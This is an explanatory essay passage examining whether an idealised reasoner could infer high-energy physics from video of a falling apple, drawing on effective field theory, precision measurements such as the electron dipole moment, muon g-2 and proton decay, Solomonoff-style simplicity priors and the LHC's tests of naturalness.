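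According to Dine (2000), *The Utility of Quantum Field Theory*, the suppressed terms most likely to be seen are those that break a symmetry of the larger terms. One such term would give neutrinos a mass by breaking the rule that the number of leptons (electrons, neutrinos and their relatives) stays the same. Dine considers neutrino masses the first sign of physics beyond the Standard Model. He guesses that they point to a scale of about 10²⁰ eV, but notes that the unknown coupling could change this enormously. With a coupling of ordinary size, the same masses would point to about 10²⁴ eV.

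### Why gravity is visible

The apple video contains a far more heavily suppressed effect. Two protons attract each other by gravity with a strength, in the units where the electric force has strength 1/137, of

Gm²/ħc = (m/M_Planck)² ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁹

where m is the proton's mass. No experiment could detect so weak a force between two protons. But the Earth contains about 3.6 × 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons, and all of them pull on the apple in the same direction. Multiplying the strength by this number and by ħc/R, where R is the Earth's radius, gives the gravitational energy of one proton at the surface:

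(6 × 10⁻³⁹) × (3.6 × 10⁵¹) × (3 × 10⁻¹⁴ eV) ≈ 0.65 eV

This is not far below the energy of a chemical bond. The other forces don't add up in this way, because positive and negative electric charges cancel in ordinary matter, and the strong and weak forces reach no further than an atomic nucleus.

A falling apple shows an effect suppressed by the Planck scale, which counts in favour of Yudkowsky's reasoner. However, gravity's carrier would be massless, and the Planck energy only sets how strongly it couples. Adding more matter therefore makes gravity easier to see but doesn't reveal which particles or laws exist at the Planck scale.

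### The charm quark in kaon data

In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark, charm, to explain why certain decays of particles called kaons were so rare. Four years later, Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated its mass from existing data.

A neutral kaon can turn into its own antiparticle through a loop that contains two W bosons and two quarks. With only the three quarks known at the time, this would happen thousands of times too strongly. Charm contributes with the opposite sign to the up quark, and the two would cancel completely if they had the same mass. What remains grows with the square of charm's mass, m_c. It splits the neutral kaon into two states whose masses differ by Δm:

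Δm/m_K ≈ (G_F² f² / 6π²) sin²θ cos²θ m_c²

Here m_K is the kaon's mass (5 × 10⁸ eV), f is a constant measured from other kaon decays (1.56 × 10⁸ eV), and θ is the angle that describes how the weak force mixes quarks, with a sine of 0.22. The measured mass difference is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ eV, which gives an m_c of about 1.6 × 10⁹ eV. Gaillard and Lee estimated about 1.5 × 10⁹ eV. In November 1974 two American laboratories found a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. The accepted charm mass is now about 1.3 × 10⁹ eV.

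The mass difference is measurable because the two states interfere. A beam of kaons alternates between particle and antiparticle about once every nanosecond, and experimenters can track this through the kaons' decays. The energy gap was also small, since the charm quark is less than three times as heavy as the kaon. Gaillard and Lee also had a theory in which the charm quark's mass was the main unknown. They could not have inferred from the kaon data alone that the missing ingredient was a quark.

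Physicists still use rare decays in this way. A B⁰ meson, which contains a bottom antiquark, should decay into two muons about once in ten billion decays, and a new heavy particle in the loop could change that rate. *Evidence for the decay B⁰ → μ⁺μ⁻* (Zuo, 2026) reports the first evidence for this decay from a single experiment, LHCb at CERN. The measured rate agrees with the Standard Model. The meson's mass is only 5.3 × 10⁹ eV, but producing enough B⁰ mesons took two years of LHC collisions.

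### Particles that get their mass from the Higgs field

The charm quark's effect on kaons grows with the quark's mass, whereas the decoupling theorem would lead one to expect it to shrink. *Low-Energy Manifestations of Heavy Particles* (1978) argues that decoupling is incomplete in theories with broken symmetries, and discusses rare kaon decays as one process in which this could be observed.

In the Standard Model, a quark's mass M is its coupling y to the Higgs field multiplied by v/√2, so y grows with M. Decoupling makes the quark's effect shrink as 1/M², but the coupling contributes factors of y², which grow as M². These factors can cancel the suppression or outweigh it, so that the effect increases with mass.

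Normally, an adjustable constant in the low-energy theory would absorb such an effect. *Natural relations and Appelquist-Carazzone decoupling theorem* connects some failures of decoupling with cases where a symmetry ties several constants together. The Standard Model's simplest version predicts that

M_W² = ρ M_Z² cos²θ_W, with ρ = 1

where the Z boson is the W's neutral partner and θ_W is the angle that describes how the weak and electric forces mix. Other experiments measure everything else in the formula, so no free constant is left to hide a change in ρ. Loops of top and bottom quarks increase ρ by about

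3G_F m_t² / (8√2π²) ≈ 0.009

for the top quark's actual mass m_t. This raises the predicted mass of the W by about 0.7 per cent.

From 1989, the LEP accelerator at CERN produced millions of Z bosons, and its detectors measured them accurately enough to reveal such shifts. By 1994, fits to the data put the top quark's mass at about 1.8 × 10¹¹ eV, with an uncertainty of around 0.2 × 10¹¹ eV. The Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago, confirmed the top quark in 1995, and its mass is now known to be about 1.7 × 10¹¹ eV. LEP's collisions had only about half the energy of the top's mass, but that was still more than ten billion times the energy of the light a webcam detects. Physicists also already expected a top quark, because the theory was inconsistent unless the bottom quark had a partner.

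This exception does not extend to very high energies. The top quark's coupling y is about 1, and a coupling much above 5 would make the theory unworkable, so a quark that gets its mass from the Higgs field cannot be much heavier than about 10¹² eV. A particle at 10²⁴ eV would need another source of mass, and the theorem would apply to that particle as usual.

### Anomaly matching

Some information about high energies reaches low energies without fading. An anomaly is a quantum effect that breaks a symmetry of the classical theory, and its size depends only on the number of massless particles and their charges. Around 1980, Gerard 't Hooft showed that a symmetry's anomaly must be the same in the high-energy theory and in the low-energy theory that replaces it, even if the two contain completely different particles. His argument adds hypothetical, very weakly interacting particles that cancel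 the anomaly, so the enlarged theory is consistent at every energy. The particles that remain at low energy must also cancel the anomaly of the added particles, so their anomaly must equal the original. One measured example is the decay of a neutral pion into two photons. Its rate depends on the square of the number of colours, the strong force's equivalent of charge. Given the quarks' known electric charges, three colours predict a rate of about 7.8 eV in energy units, close to the measured value, while one colour would give 0.9 eV. A low-energy experiment can therefore determine the exact number of colours. But many high-energy theories have the same anomalies, and anomalies don't reveal the masses of heavy particles.

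### The electron's electric dipole moment

Current searches for unknown particles look for tiny departures from what known physics predicts. One of the most sensitive looks for an electric dipole moment in the electron, a slight separation of charge along the direction of its spin. Running time backwards would reverse the spin but not the separation, so a dipole moment would show that the laws of physics distinguish between the two directions of time. This distinction is weak in the Standard Model. *Electric Dipole Moments as Precision Probes of CP-Violating Top-Quark Interactions in SMEFT* (Kala, Nandi and Saha, 2026) puts the dipole moment predicted by the Standard Model at around 10⁻⁴¹ e cm, where e is the electron's charge. This is more than a hundred billion times smaller than the current experimental limit, so known physics contributes almost nothing that could be mistaken for the effect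 of an unknown particle.

Roussy, Caldwell and colleagues (2022), in *A new bound on the electron's electric dipole moment*, set that limit with trapped ions of hafnium fluoride. Inside each molecule, an electron experiences an effective electric field of about 23 billion volts per centimetre, although the field applied from outside is only 58. The experiment went like this:

1. Trap about 20,000 ions and put the electron spins into a superposition of pointing along the internal field and against it.
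2. Wait up to three seconds. A dipole moment would give the two spin directions slightly different energies, and their quantum phases would drift apart.
3. Do this at the same time for molecules pointing in opposite directions, and subtract the results. Most of the noise is the same in both groups and cancels.
4. Repeat with the magnetic field and other settings reversed, since a real dipole moment would respond to the reversals in a known way.

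After about 620 hours of data, Roussy and colleagues detected no electric dipole moment in the electron and concluded that any such moment is below 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm. Their measurement was sensitive to energy shifts of 10⁻¹⁹ eV. In many theories, this limit excludes new particles with masses up to about 4 × 10¹³ eV, beyond the direct reach of the LHC, if they couple as strongly as the electric force.

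*Physics Briefing Book* (2025) gives the sensitivity of a dipole moment measurement as proportional to TE√N, where T is the time spent in the electric field E and N is the number of particles detected. The dipole moment falls as 1/M², so doubling the mass reached with the same apparatus takes 16 times as much data. Experimenters therefore try to improve the apparatus. *Compact Actively-Shielded Magnetic Field Coil within Mu-Metal Shields* (Liu, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes magnetic shielding for ACME III, an experiment that could set a limit up to 40 times below that of its predecessor. Even a 40-fold improvement would extend the mass reached by only about a factor of six.

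### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and the number g gives its strength. The simplest relativistic theory predicts that g is exactly 2. Loops of virtual particles increase it slightly, by a fraction a = (g − 2)/2. A heavy particle of mass M usually contributes to a in proportion to m²/M², where m is the mass of the particle being measured, so the muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to such particles than the electron.

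At Fermilab, physicists stored muons in a magnetic ring and measured how much faster the muons' spins turned than the muons circled the ring. This difference would be zero if g were exactly 2, so the experiment measures a directly. Each muon decays into a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to leave in the direction of the muon's spin, so the count of these positrons rises and falls as the spins turn. The physicists also used proton spins to measure the magnetic field.

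Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give these values:

| Source | Value of a | Uncertainty, parts per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab, all data | 0.001165920705 | 127 |
| World average of experiments | 0.001165920715 | 124 |
| Standard Model, 2025 | 0.00116592033 | 530 |

The predicted value of the muon's magnetic moment and the world average of its measurements differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Earlier predictions differed from experiment by about 3.5 standard deviations, which many physicists took as a hint of new particles. The gap shrank mainly because the prediction changed. The hardest part of the calculation involves virtual particles that interact through the strong force. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) explains that a new measurement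 of electron–positron collisions disagreed so badly with older ones that the data could not be combined sensibly. The theorists used computer simulations of the strong force instead, and their prediction moved up. Nobody has yet explained the disagreement between the collision experiments.

Hertzog and Hoferichter calculate that if theory were as precise as experiment, measurements of the muon's magnetic anomaly, *a*, could reveal particles up to about 6 × 10¹¹ eV, even without any special enhancement of their effects. By the same formula, today's combined uncertainty from theory and experiment corresponds to about 3 × 10¹¹ eV. The experiment is already four times more precise than the theory, so measuring more muons would hardly help. Even with a perfect measurement of *a*, a reasoner would learn little about heavy particles until it could accurately calculate the contribution of all the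 known particles.

### Proton decay

The largest terms in the Standard Model do not allow a proton to decay. A dimension-six term could, and the proton's lifetime would then be roughly Λ⁴/m⁵, where m is the proton's mass and Λ is the energy scale of the new physics. A lifetime of 10³⁴ years corresponds to a Λ of about 10²⁵ eV, only about a thousand times below the Planck scale, although the decay would release less than 10⁹ eV.

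The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors a large tank of purified water, under about a kilometre of rock, for the flashes of light that proton decays would produce. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) looked for decays into a positron or antimuon plus an invisible massless particle, using data equivalent to observing 401,000 tonnes of water for a year, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵ proton-years. It found no significant signal above the neutrino background and put the lifetime above 1.72 × 10³³ years for the positron decay and 0.61 × 10³³ years for the antimuon decay. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰* (2026) used the same data to look for decays that produce two neutral pions. For the simpler decay into a positron and one neutral pion, Super-Kamiokande's lower limit on the lifetime is above 10³⁴ years.

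| Search | Energy involved | Energy scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Electron's electric dipole moment | 10⁻¹⁹ eV shift | 4 × 10¹³ eV |
| Muon's magnetic moment | 3 × 10⁹ eV muons | 3 × 10¹¹ eV |
| Proton decay | 10⁹ eV | 10²⁵ eV |

The last column assumes couplings of a particular size, and the figure for proton decay applies only to physics that lets protons decay.

### Could ordinary footage show any of this?

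In all three experiments, most of the work goes into removing competing effects. The experimenters start with samples they understand well, such as purified water or ions in a single quantum state, and then keep out disturbances. ACME III's metal shields reduce outside magnetic fields by a factor of up to 100,000. The hafnium fluoride apparatus has no magnetic shields because it responds mainly to magnetic fields that rotate with its electric field, 375,000 times a second, as Caldwell, Roussy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic and statistical uncertainty evaluation of the HfF⁺ electron electric dipole moment experiment*. In two of the searches, a symmetry also makes the known background small. No symmetry does this for the muon, so physicists have to calculate its background to many decimal places.

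Filming an apple offers none of these advantages. Each particle in the apple has a thermal energy of about 0.025 eV, more than 10¹⁷ times the shift that Roussy and colleagues could detect. The apple contains about 3 × 10²⁵ protons, so if protons live for at least 10³⁴ years, one would decay at most about once every 300 million years.

A webcam can, however, detect some known particles. A 100-gram apple contains enough radioactive potassium for about three decays a second, nearly all of them beta decays, but most of the electrons stop inside the fruit. Muons from cosmic rays are easier to detect. About one a minute passes through each square centimetre at sea level, so a webcam sensor of a tenth of a square centimetre would record one roughly every ten minutes. The chance of a muon in three particular frames is about one in 6,000. It would leave a bright speck or a short streak, which the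 camera's noise reduction would probably erase. A faulty pixel or natural radioactivity could also produce the same mark.

Accidents of this kind have led to discoveries. In 1896 Henri Becquerel left a uranium salt on a wrapped photographic plate in a drawer, and later found its image on the plate. Much of the radiation that got through the wrapping was electrons from beta decay, so the accidental image contained evidence of the weak force. But the image did not show what had caused it, and it took 38 years of experiments to reach Fermi's theory of beta decay.

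Everyday facts can also rule out theories. The physicist Maurice Goldhaber pointed out that if protons lived for less than about 10¹⁶ years, the radiation from our own bodies would kill us. By the formula above, our survival rules out physics that lets protons decay at scales below roughly 10²⁰ eV, unless its couplings are very small. This is probably the best example for someone who thinks existing observations are underused, because it constrains physics at very high energies without any apparatus. However, it excludes only one kind of theory and doesn't identify the right one.

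### Different theories with the same low-energy effects

Even a clear signal of new physics might not be enough to identify its source. Roussy and colleagues' limit, like Fermi's constant, depends on the ratio of a particle's mass to its coupling. If the coupling were as strong as the strong force, the mass limit would rise from 4 × 10¹³ eV to about 4 × 10¹⁴ eV, and if it were a hundred times weaker than the electric force, the limit would fall to about 4 × 10¹¹ eV.

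The same experiment has a second ambiguity, because a new force between electrons and atomic nuclei, with strength C_S, would shift the molecule's energy in the same way as a dipole moment d_e. Kala and colleagues express the signal in different molecules as a multiple of d_e plus a multiple of C_S, with the signal in thousandths of a radian per second, d_e in units of 10⁻²⁷ e cm, and C_S in units of 10⁻⁷.

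| Molecule | Multiple of d_e | Multiple of C_S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium fluoride ion | 34.9 | 32 | 1.09 |
| Ytterbium fluoride | 19.6 | 17.6 | 1.11 |
| Thorium monoxide | 121 | 182 | 0.66 |

A measurement on one molecule gives only the sum of the effects of the electron's electric dipole moment and C_S. Combining measurements on hafnium fluoride and ytterbium fluoride would hardly help separate them, because the ratio of the molecule's sensitivities to the two quantities is nearly the same in both. The ratio differs more in thorium monoxide, so combining its measurement with the one on hafnium fluoride limits both quantities at once. The limit on the dipole moment is then 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ e cm, five times weaker than if C_S is assumed to be zero.

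Many high-energy causes could also produce the same dipole moment. Kala and colleagues study unusual interactions of the top quark that could give dipole moments to electrons, neutrons, protons and atoms. Each interaction affects these dipole moments in different proportions, so the researchers combine measurements of several to narrow down the possibilities. They conclude that a future search for the proton's dipole moment could considerably tighten the limits on several of the interactions. The general problem is much larger, because in the effective theory that extends the Standard Model, the dimension-six terms that conserve the number of protons and neutrons have 2,499 independent coefficients, and experiments have measured only some combinations of them.

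Neutrino masses are an especially difficult case because at least three kinds of heavy particle could produce the same dimension-five term: a fermion with no charge, a family of three fermions, or a family of three particles without spin. With suitable couplings, all three lead to the same pattern of neutrino masses. Their other low-energy effects differ, but for a particle of 10²⁴ eV these are typically suppressed by (v/M)², or about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. Alternatively, neutrinos may get their masses from the Higgs field as other particles do, without any new heavy particle. Physicists are looking for a rare nuclear decay that could rule out this possibility, but observing it would not show which of the heavy particles exists.

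## Can a preference for simple laws replace the missing data?

Several kinds of heavy particle could give neutrinos the same masses, so measuring those masses more precisely will not show which kind exists. A reasoner can still favour one explanation because it is simpler. Yudkowsky's superintelligence depends heavily on this preference, and much of the disagreement over the apple is about how much a reasoner can infer from it.

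### When two theories predict the same data

For any two theories A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

where P(data | A) is the likelihood of the data under A. If the two likelihoods are equal, the fraction is one and the odds do not change. Any confidence in A over B then comes entirely from the prior. In Solomonoff induction, a theory with a shorter program then keeps its head start however much data arrives.

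For the apple, a relativistic shift of 10⁻¹⁶ metres, measured with camera errors of 0.1 millimetres, provides about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ nats of evidence per measurement. One bit of program length equals 0.69 nats, so a reasoner would need about 10²⁴ measurements to overcome a one-bit advantage for Newton. Using a different programming language could change the difference in program length by far more than one bit, in either direction.

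The same rule applies to constants. Beta decay gives little more than the ratio of the W boson's coupling to its mass. If a reasoner has no prior view about the mass and thinks the coupling could be anything from 0.1 to 3, its estimate of the mass will still be uncertain by a factor of 30 after a billion decays. To reduce that uncertainty, it needs a narrower prior or a theory that fixes the coupling.

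### Laws without their constants

A preference for simple laws might lead to the right structure, such as which fields exist and which symmetries they obey, but it helps much less with the constants. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, counts 14 observable constants behind the masses and mixing of the quarks and charged leptons. The strengths of the three forces and two constants for the Higgs field bring the total to the Standard Model's usual 19, and neutrino masses add at least seven more.

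Writing a constant to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits, so 19 constants take only 190 bits. But those bits have to come from measurements that depend on the constants. A prior based on program length favours round numbers, although nature's constants show little sign of being round. The inverse of the electric force's strength, for example, is measured at 137.036. Arthur Eddington argued from pure theory that it was exactly 136, then revised this to 137 when the measurements changed.

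Theorists have occasionally found a simple relation between constants. In 1977 Fritzsch proposed that the tangent of the angle that mixes the lighter quarks equals the square root of the ratio of the down quark's mass to the strange quark's. The two sides are about 0.23 and 0.22. Peskin says of later attempts that "it has been all downhill since then". One reason is that 40 of the 54 parameters in the Standard Model's equations for these masses have no observable effect, so many different underlying patterns would produce the same measurements.

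String theory once seemed likely to supply the numbers as well. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and has no adjustable dimensionless constants, so theorists hoped to calculate quantities such as the ratio of the electron's mass to the muon's. But as Dimopoulos (2026) recalls in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, they slowly realised that a single set of equations can have many solutions, each with its own low-energy laws. A commonly quoted estimate is 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions. Picking out ours would take about 1,660 bits of information, most of which would have to come from observation.

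### What relativity and quantum mechanics imply together

A prior can achieve more when it favours general principles, because some principles are hard to satisfy together. Weinberg, in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, a talk from 1996, starts with quantum mechanics and adds two others. Lorentz invariance is the rule that the laws, including the speed of light, are the same for all observers in steady motion. Cluster decomposition is a form of locality, and says that distant experiments give unrelated results. The argument goes roughly like this:

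1. Quantum mechanics and Lorentz invariance together allow only certain types of particle, which differ in mass and spin.
2. Any process can be described with mathematical operations that create and remove particles.
3. Cluster decomposition limits how these operations can combine, since otherwise an experiment here could depend on one far away.
4. Lorentz invariance requires interactions at two points to be independent if light could not travel between them in time. The operations satisfy this if they combine into fields, and each field that removes a particle must also create its antiparticle.

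Weinberg concludes that any theory obeying these principles at low energy will very probably look like a quantum field theory there. He calls this a "folk theorem" because nobody has stated it precisely, let alone proved it. String theory fits the theorem because it looks like a quantum field theory at low energy, though it is not an ordinary one at high energy. We can therefore learn a lot about low-energy physics from the principles, including that antimatter exists, but they don't determine the high-energy theory.

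Gravity is the most impressive case. Suppose that a massless particle of spin 2, the graviton, carries it. In the 1960s Weinberg considered a collision that also emits a graviton of very low energy, and showed that Lorentz invariance requires

Σ f p (incoming particles) = Σ f p (outgoing particles)

where p is a particle's energy and momentum, and f is the strength of its coupling to gravitons. Conservation of energy and momentum already requires the same equation without f. Both can hold in every possible collision only if f is the same for all particles. Gravity then acts on everything in the same way, which is the equivalence principle. For a massless particle of spin 1, the same argument gives the conservation of electric charge. For spin 3 and above, the only solution is f = 0, so such particles cannot carry a long-range force.

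Gravitons have energy too, so they must interact with each other. That interaction carries energy, which requires another term in the equations, and so on without end. Richard Feynman worked through the start of this series in the early 1960s, and in 1970 Stanley Deser showed that the whole series adds up to Einstein's equations.

A reasoner must still justify choosing spin 2. Particles of spin 1 make like charges repel, so they cannot explain why all matter attracts. Spin 0 produces attraction, and in 1913 Gunnar Nordström published a relativistic theory of gravity of this kind. An apple would fall in practically the same way in Nordström's theory as in Einstein's. Astronomical data rule out Nordström's theory because it predicts that starlight does not bend and that Mercury's orbit drifts in the wrong direction.

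*Spacetime emergence* (Schneider, 2024) also describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether the spin-2 argument derives general relativity. Linnemann, Smeenk and Baker object that the argument either relies on general relativity or leads to an absurd number of alternative pictures, each with a different background spacetime. Salimkhani replies that one theory can reduce to another even if people needed the finished theory to find the steps of the reduction. This seems right for an ideal reasoner, which could find the steps by brute search. But Schneider points out that a local theory of gravitons leaves out the overall shape of spacetime, such as whether space is closed, so a reasoner would have to learn that in some other way.

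### The premises are missing from the video

Both arguments start from relativity and quantum mechanics, neither of which is evident in the apple's motion. Of the three principles, everyday footage supports only cluster decomposition, since apples fall the same way whatever is happening in the next town. This is also true in Newton's mechanics and in Newton–Cartan theory.

A defender could answer that the reasoner might adopt the other premises because they are elegant. Hermann Minkowski suggested something similar in 1908, saying that a mathematician could have guessed relativity because its symmetries are more intelligible than Newton's. But Minkowski said this three years after Einstein's paper, and whether the symmetries are simpler depends on how one counts. Newton's rule for converting positions and times to those of an observer moving at speed v is

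x′ = x − vt, t′ = t

and the relativistic rule is

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²/c²), t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newton's rule has fewer symbols and no extra constant, but the relativistic rule treats space and time more alike, which a mathematician may value more. A reasoner that measures simplicity in bits could prefer either rule, depending on which mathematical ideas its programming language can express briefly.

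*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that a built-in tendency towards the right answer is itself a form of knowledge, and has to come from somewhere. Its extreme example is a neural network that, by incredible luck, starts with the same settings as a fully trained one. Solomonoff induction's general preference for short programs is far less specific, so the objection is weaker against it than against a reasoner whose prior already favours curved spacetime.

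### Why low-energy laws look simple

Weinberg's more basic reason to distrust simplicity is that physicists cannot assume an effective theory's Lagrangian is simple. Complicated terms are too small to notice at low energy, so the known laws would look simple whether or not the deeper laws are.

For example, when Paul Dirac wrote his equation for the electron in 1928, he could have added a term that gave the electron an arbitrary extra magnetic moment. Leaving the term out worked well, and Dirac might have justified this by saying that it was ugly and unnecessary. Weinberg thinks such choices make "good strategies but bad rationales". If a term of this kind exists with a cutoff of 10²⁵ eV, it changes the electron's magnetic moment by only about 5 parts in 10²⁰, too little to detect with the best measurement, which is accurate to about one part in 10¹³.

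A preference for simple laws has also misled physicists about neutrinos. The simplest version of the Standard Model gives them no mass, and most physicists worked with that version for decades, although since the late 1960s detectors had been counting fewer neutrinos from the Sun than predicted. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector found strong evidence that neutrinos have mass, which also turned out to explain the shortage. In the 1996 talk, Weinberg had offered to "bet very strong odds" that small terms violate the conservation of leptons. The dimension-five term that could explain neutrino masses violates it.

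Defenders can reply that the ban on assuming simplicity applies only to effective theories. Weinberg allows that such assumptions might be appropriate for a fundamental theory, and the programs in Solomonoff induction are candidates for such a theory. If the fundamental theory is short, it determines all the coefficients of the effective theory. This reply is good in principle, but choosing between two short fundamental theories with the same leading terms requires measuring the small terms, which the apple video doesn't contain.

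### The cost of linking laws to pixels

A hypothesis about a video has to predict pixels, so besides laws of physics it needs bridge rules, which specify the camera, where it points, how it encodes colour and why there is an apple in front of it. In Solomonoff induction, both the laws and the bridge rules count towards the program's length.

Suppose the laws take 32,000 bits and the bridge rules take a megabyte, or 8 million bits, which some defenders consider plausible. A rival with laws twice as long but bridge rules 1 per cent shorter would be 48,000 bits shorter overall, so the reasoner would prefer it by a factor of 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰. An ideal reasoner might therefore settle on strange laws that happen to make cameras and apples easy to describe.

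Defenders point out that three frames contain 149 million bits, so even long bridge rules could save more bits than they add, though much of that data is noise or repetition. Two theories of gravity can also share the same bridge rules, in which case the length of those rules doesn't affect the comparison. This applies only to theories that contain the same cameras and apples. A program that just moves a shaded red shape down a picture doesn't need most of the bridge rules.

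A more ambitious reply is that short laws and a simple starting state might generate the whole universe, in which case the program would only have to add a place and time within it. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so roughly 330 bits are enough to specify one cubic metre during one second. However, quantum mechanics makes many events random, probably including some of the mutations that led to apples. The program would have to specify these outcomes too, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

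### Pictures with no gravity behind them

Titotal's reply to Yudkowsky includes computer-generated pictures drawn without any theory of gravity, which are an example of data with misleadingly simple causes. Titotal adds that anyone simulating a falling apple would include only the simplest laws needed, so a reasoner that might be in a simulation has even less reason to believe in general relativity. A constant downward acceleration is enough to simulate an apple falling in a room.

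Defenders reply that Blender, the 3D graphics program behind the picture of the grass, is much larger than the laws of physics, so a preference for short programs should favour a real apple. They also say that the reasoner can draw conclusions on the condition that the camera is real. That condition is reasonable, but a renderer can be very small, which weakens the size comparison. *Elevated*, a 2009 animation by hobbyists, produces a flight over snowy mountains, with music, from a 4-kilobyte program. The program relies on graphics software already on the computer, but it is about as long as the 32,000 bits allowed earlier for the laws of physics.

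Titotal also objects that Newtonian gravity requires an enormously heavy object outside the picture, but Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions, not heavy objects. Specifying an object 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple takes about five bits for the exponent, so an off-screen planet adds very little to the description's length. The stronger objection is that the planet doesn't improve the predictions, since constant acceleration fits the frames equally well with a shorter program.

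### A preference that the LHC tested

Particle physicists have already tested a similar preference, called naturalness, on a large scale. Naturalness is the expectation that large quantities in a theory do not cancel almost perfectly without a reason. Like the preference for simplicity, it concerns laws that nobody has yet observed.

The main example is the mass of the Higgs boson, which depends on a constant whose measured size is about (10¹¹ eV)². According to Peskin, the largest quantum correction to this constant comes from loops of top quarks and is roughly 3Λ²/8π², where Λ is the energy at which new physics takes over.

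| Energy of the new physics | Correction divided by the measured value |
|---|---|
| 10¹² eV | 4 |
| 10¹³ eV | 400 |
| 10²⁵ eV | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV (Planck scale) | 5 × 10³² |

If the new physics is at the Planck scale, something must cancel the correction to about 33 digits. Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, compares this to finding that two similar galaxies have almost the same number of stars. The correction stays below ten times the measured value only if Λ is less than about 1.6 × 10¹² eV, which is within the LHC's reach.

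This kind of reasoning had worked before. *Physics Briefing Book* credits it with the prediction of the charm quark. The most popular application to the Higgs was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. The partners' corrections have the opposite sign, so the largest corrections cancel. In 1991, physicists extrapolated the measured strengths of the three forces to higher energies and found that they would meet at about 2 × 10²⁵ eV if supersymmetric partners existed, but would not meet otherwise. Dimopoulos, one of the theory's founders, says many physicists gave in to the temptation to treat this as confirmation.

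The LHC has found none of the partners. Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, give the strongest limits as follows:

| Hypothetical particles | Masses excluded up to about |
|---|---|
| Partners of gluons and of the lighter quarks | 2.4 × 10¹² eV |
| Partners of the top and bottom quarks | 1.3 × 10¹² eV |
| Partners of the W, Z, photon and Higgs | 10¹² eV |

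Newer searches have also found no supersymmetric particles. The ATLAS collaboration's *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) includes data from 2022 and 2023 and excludes partners of the top quark up to 1.06 × 10¹² eV for one type of decay. The CMS collaboration's *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (2026) excludes charginos, which are mixtures of the partners of the W and the charged Higgs, up to 1.12 × 10¹² eV.

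All these limits depend on assumptions about the other new particles. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) finds that the limit for the lighter quarks' partners depends on the mass of the gluon's partner. Constantin and colleagues report that in a more flexible model with 19 parameters, a top partner as light as 4 × 10¹¹ eV could have escaped detection. They also describe a milder definition of naturalness that requires only the Higgs's partners to be light, below about 2 to 4 × 10¹¹ eV. According to *What has the LHC told us about the electroweakino sector* (2026), one ATLAS search excludes masses from 1.3 × 10¹¹ to 9.4 × 10¹¹ eV for these partners, but only if they always decay to Higgs bosons.

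Physicists disagree about what the failure means. A contributor to *Particle Theory and Theoretical Cosmology* (2025) calls naturalness a "red herring", arguing that nobody can calculate masses from first principles, so it makes no sense to call one unnaturally small. Peskin still finds the models compelling and criticises theorists who now deny having predicted new particles. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) argues that the expectation was reasonable but turned out wrong, and that talk of a crisis shows how much physicists had over-trusted it. Dimopoulos now favours split supersymmetry, which abandons a natural Higgs mass and keeps only some of the partners light.

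According to Wells, the result is not decisive because the argument for a very heavy Higgs rests on three assumptions: a conventional quantum field theory just below the Planck scale, constants whose values do not depend on their low-energy consequences, and many undiscovered heavy particles. The Higgs is light, so at least one assumption is false or nature contains an extreme coincidence, but the LHC's results do not show which. Wells calls a cancellation extreme only if it is finer than one part in a million. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), the known solutions now require cancellations generally finer than one part in a hundred, which is uncomfortable but far less than 33 digits.

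A prior based on program length might have done better than naturalness here. Specifying a cancellation to one part in 5 × 10³² takes about 110 bits. The general supersymmetric model has more than 100 free parameters, and specifying them at ten bits each would take at least 1,000 bits. On this rough count, the reasoner would have accepted the coincidence and expected no new particles, and the LHC has found none so far. Supersymmetry's supporters would answer that a simpler mechanism probably sets those parameters, but they have not identified it.

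### What Einstein could have inferred

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues from the history of general relativity that large language models could not have invented the theory. Newton's theory had almost no errors left to correct. Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to one part in a billion, and astronomers blamed the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that nobody could have obtained Einstein's axioms by finding patterns in the data, and that a system trying to compress the data might just have patched Newton's theory.

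If Mercury's orbit were the only evidence, a preference for simple laws would probably favor adjusting Newton's law over adopting curved spacetime. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Specifying that change takes about 30 bits, far fewer than specifying curved spacetime. But more precise work on the Moon's orbit later ruled it out, and it did not resolve the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and a universal speed limit. Zahavy accepts that a conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations prompted Einstein's search, and that a modern AI could plausibly notice it. Since Maxwell's equations came from experiments, Einstein's axioms depended more on data than Zahavy suggests. The paper also reports no experiment with a language model,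 so its conclusion about what such models can do remains untested.

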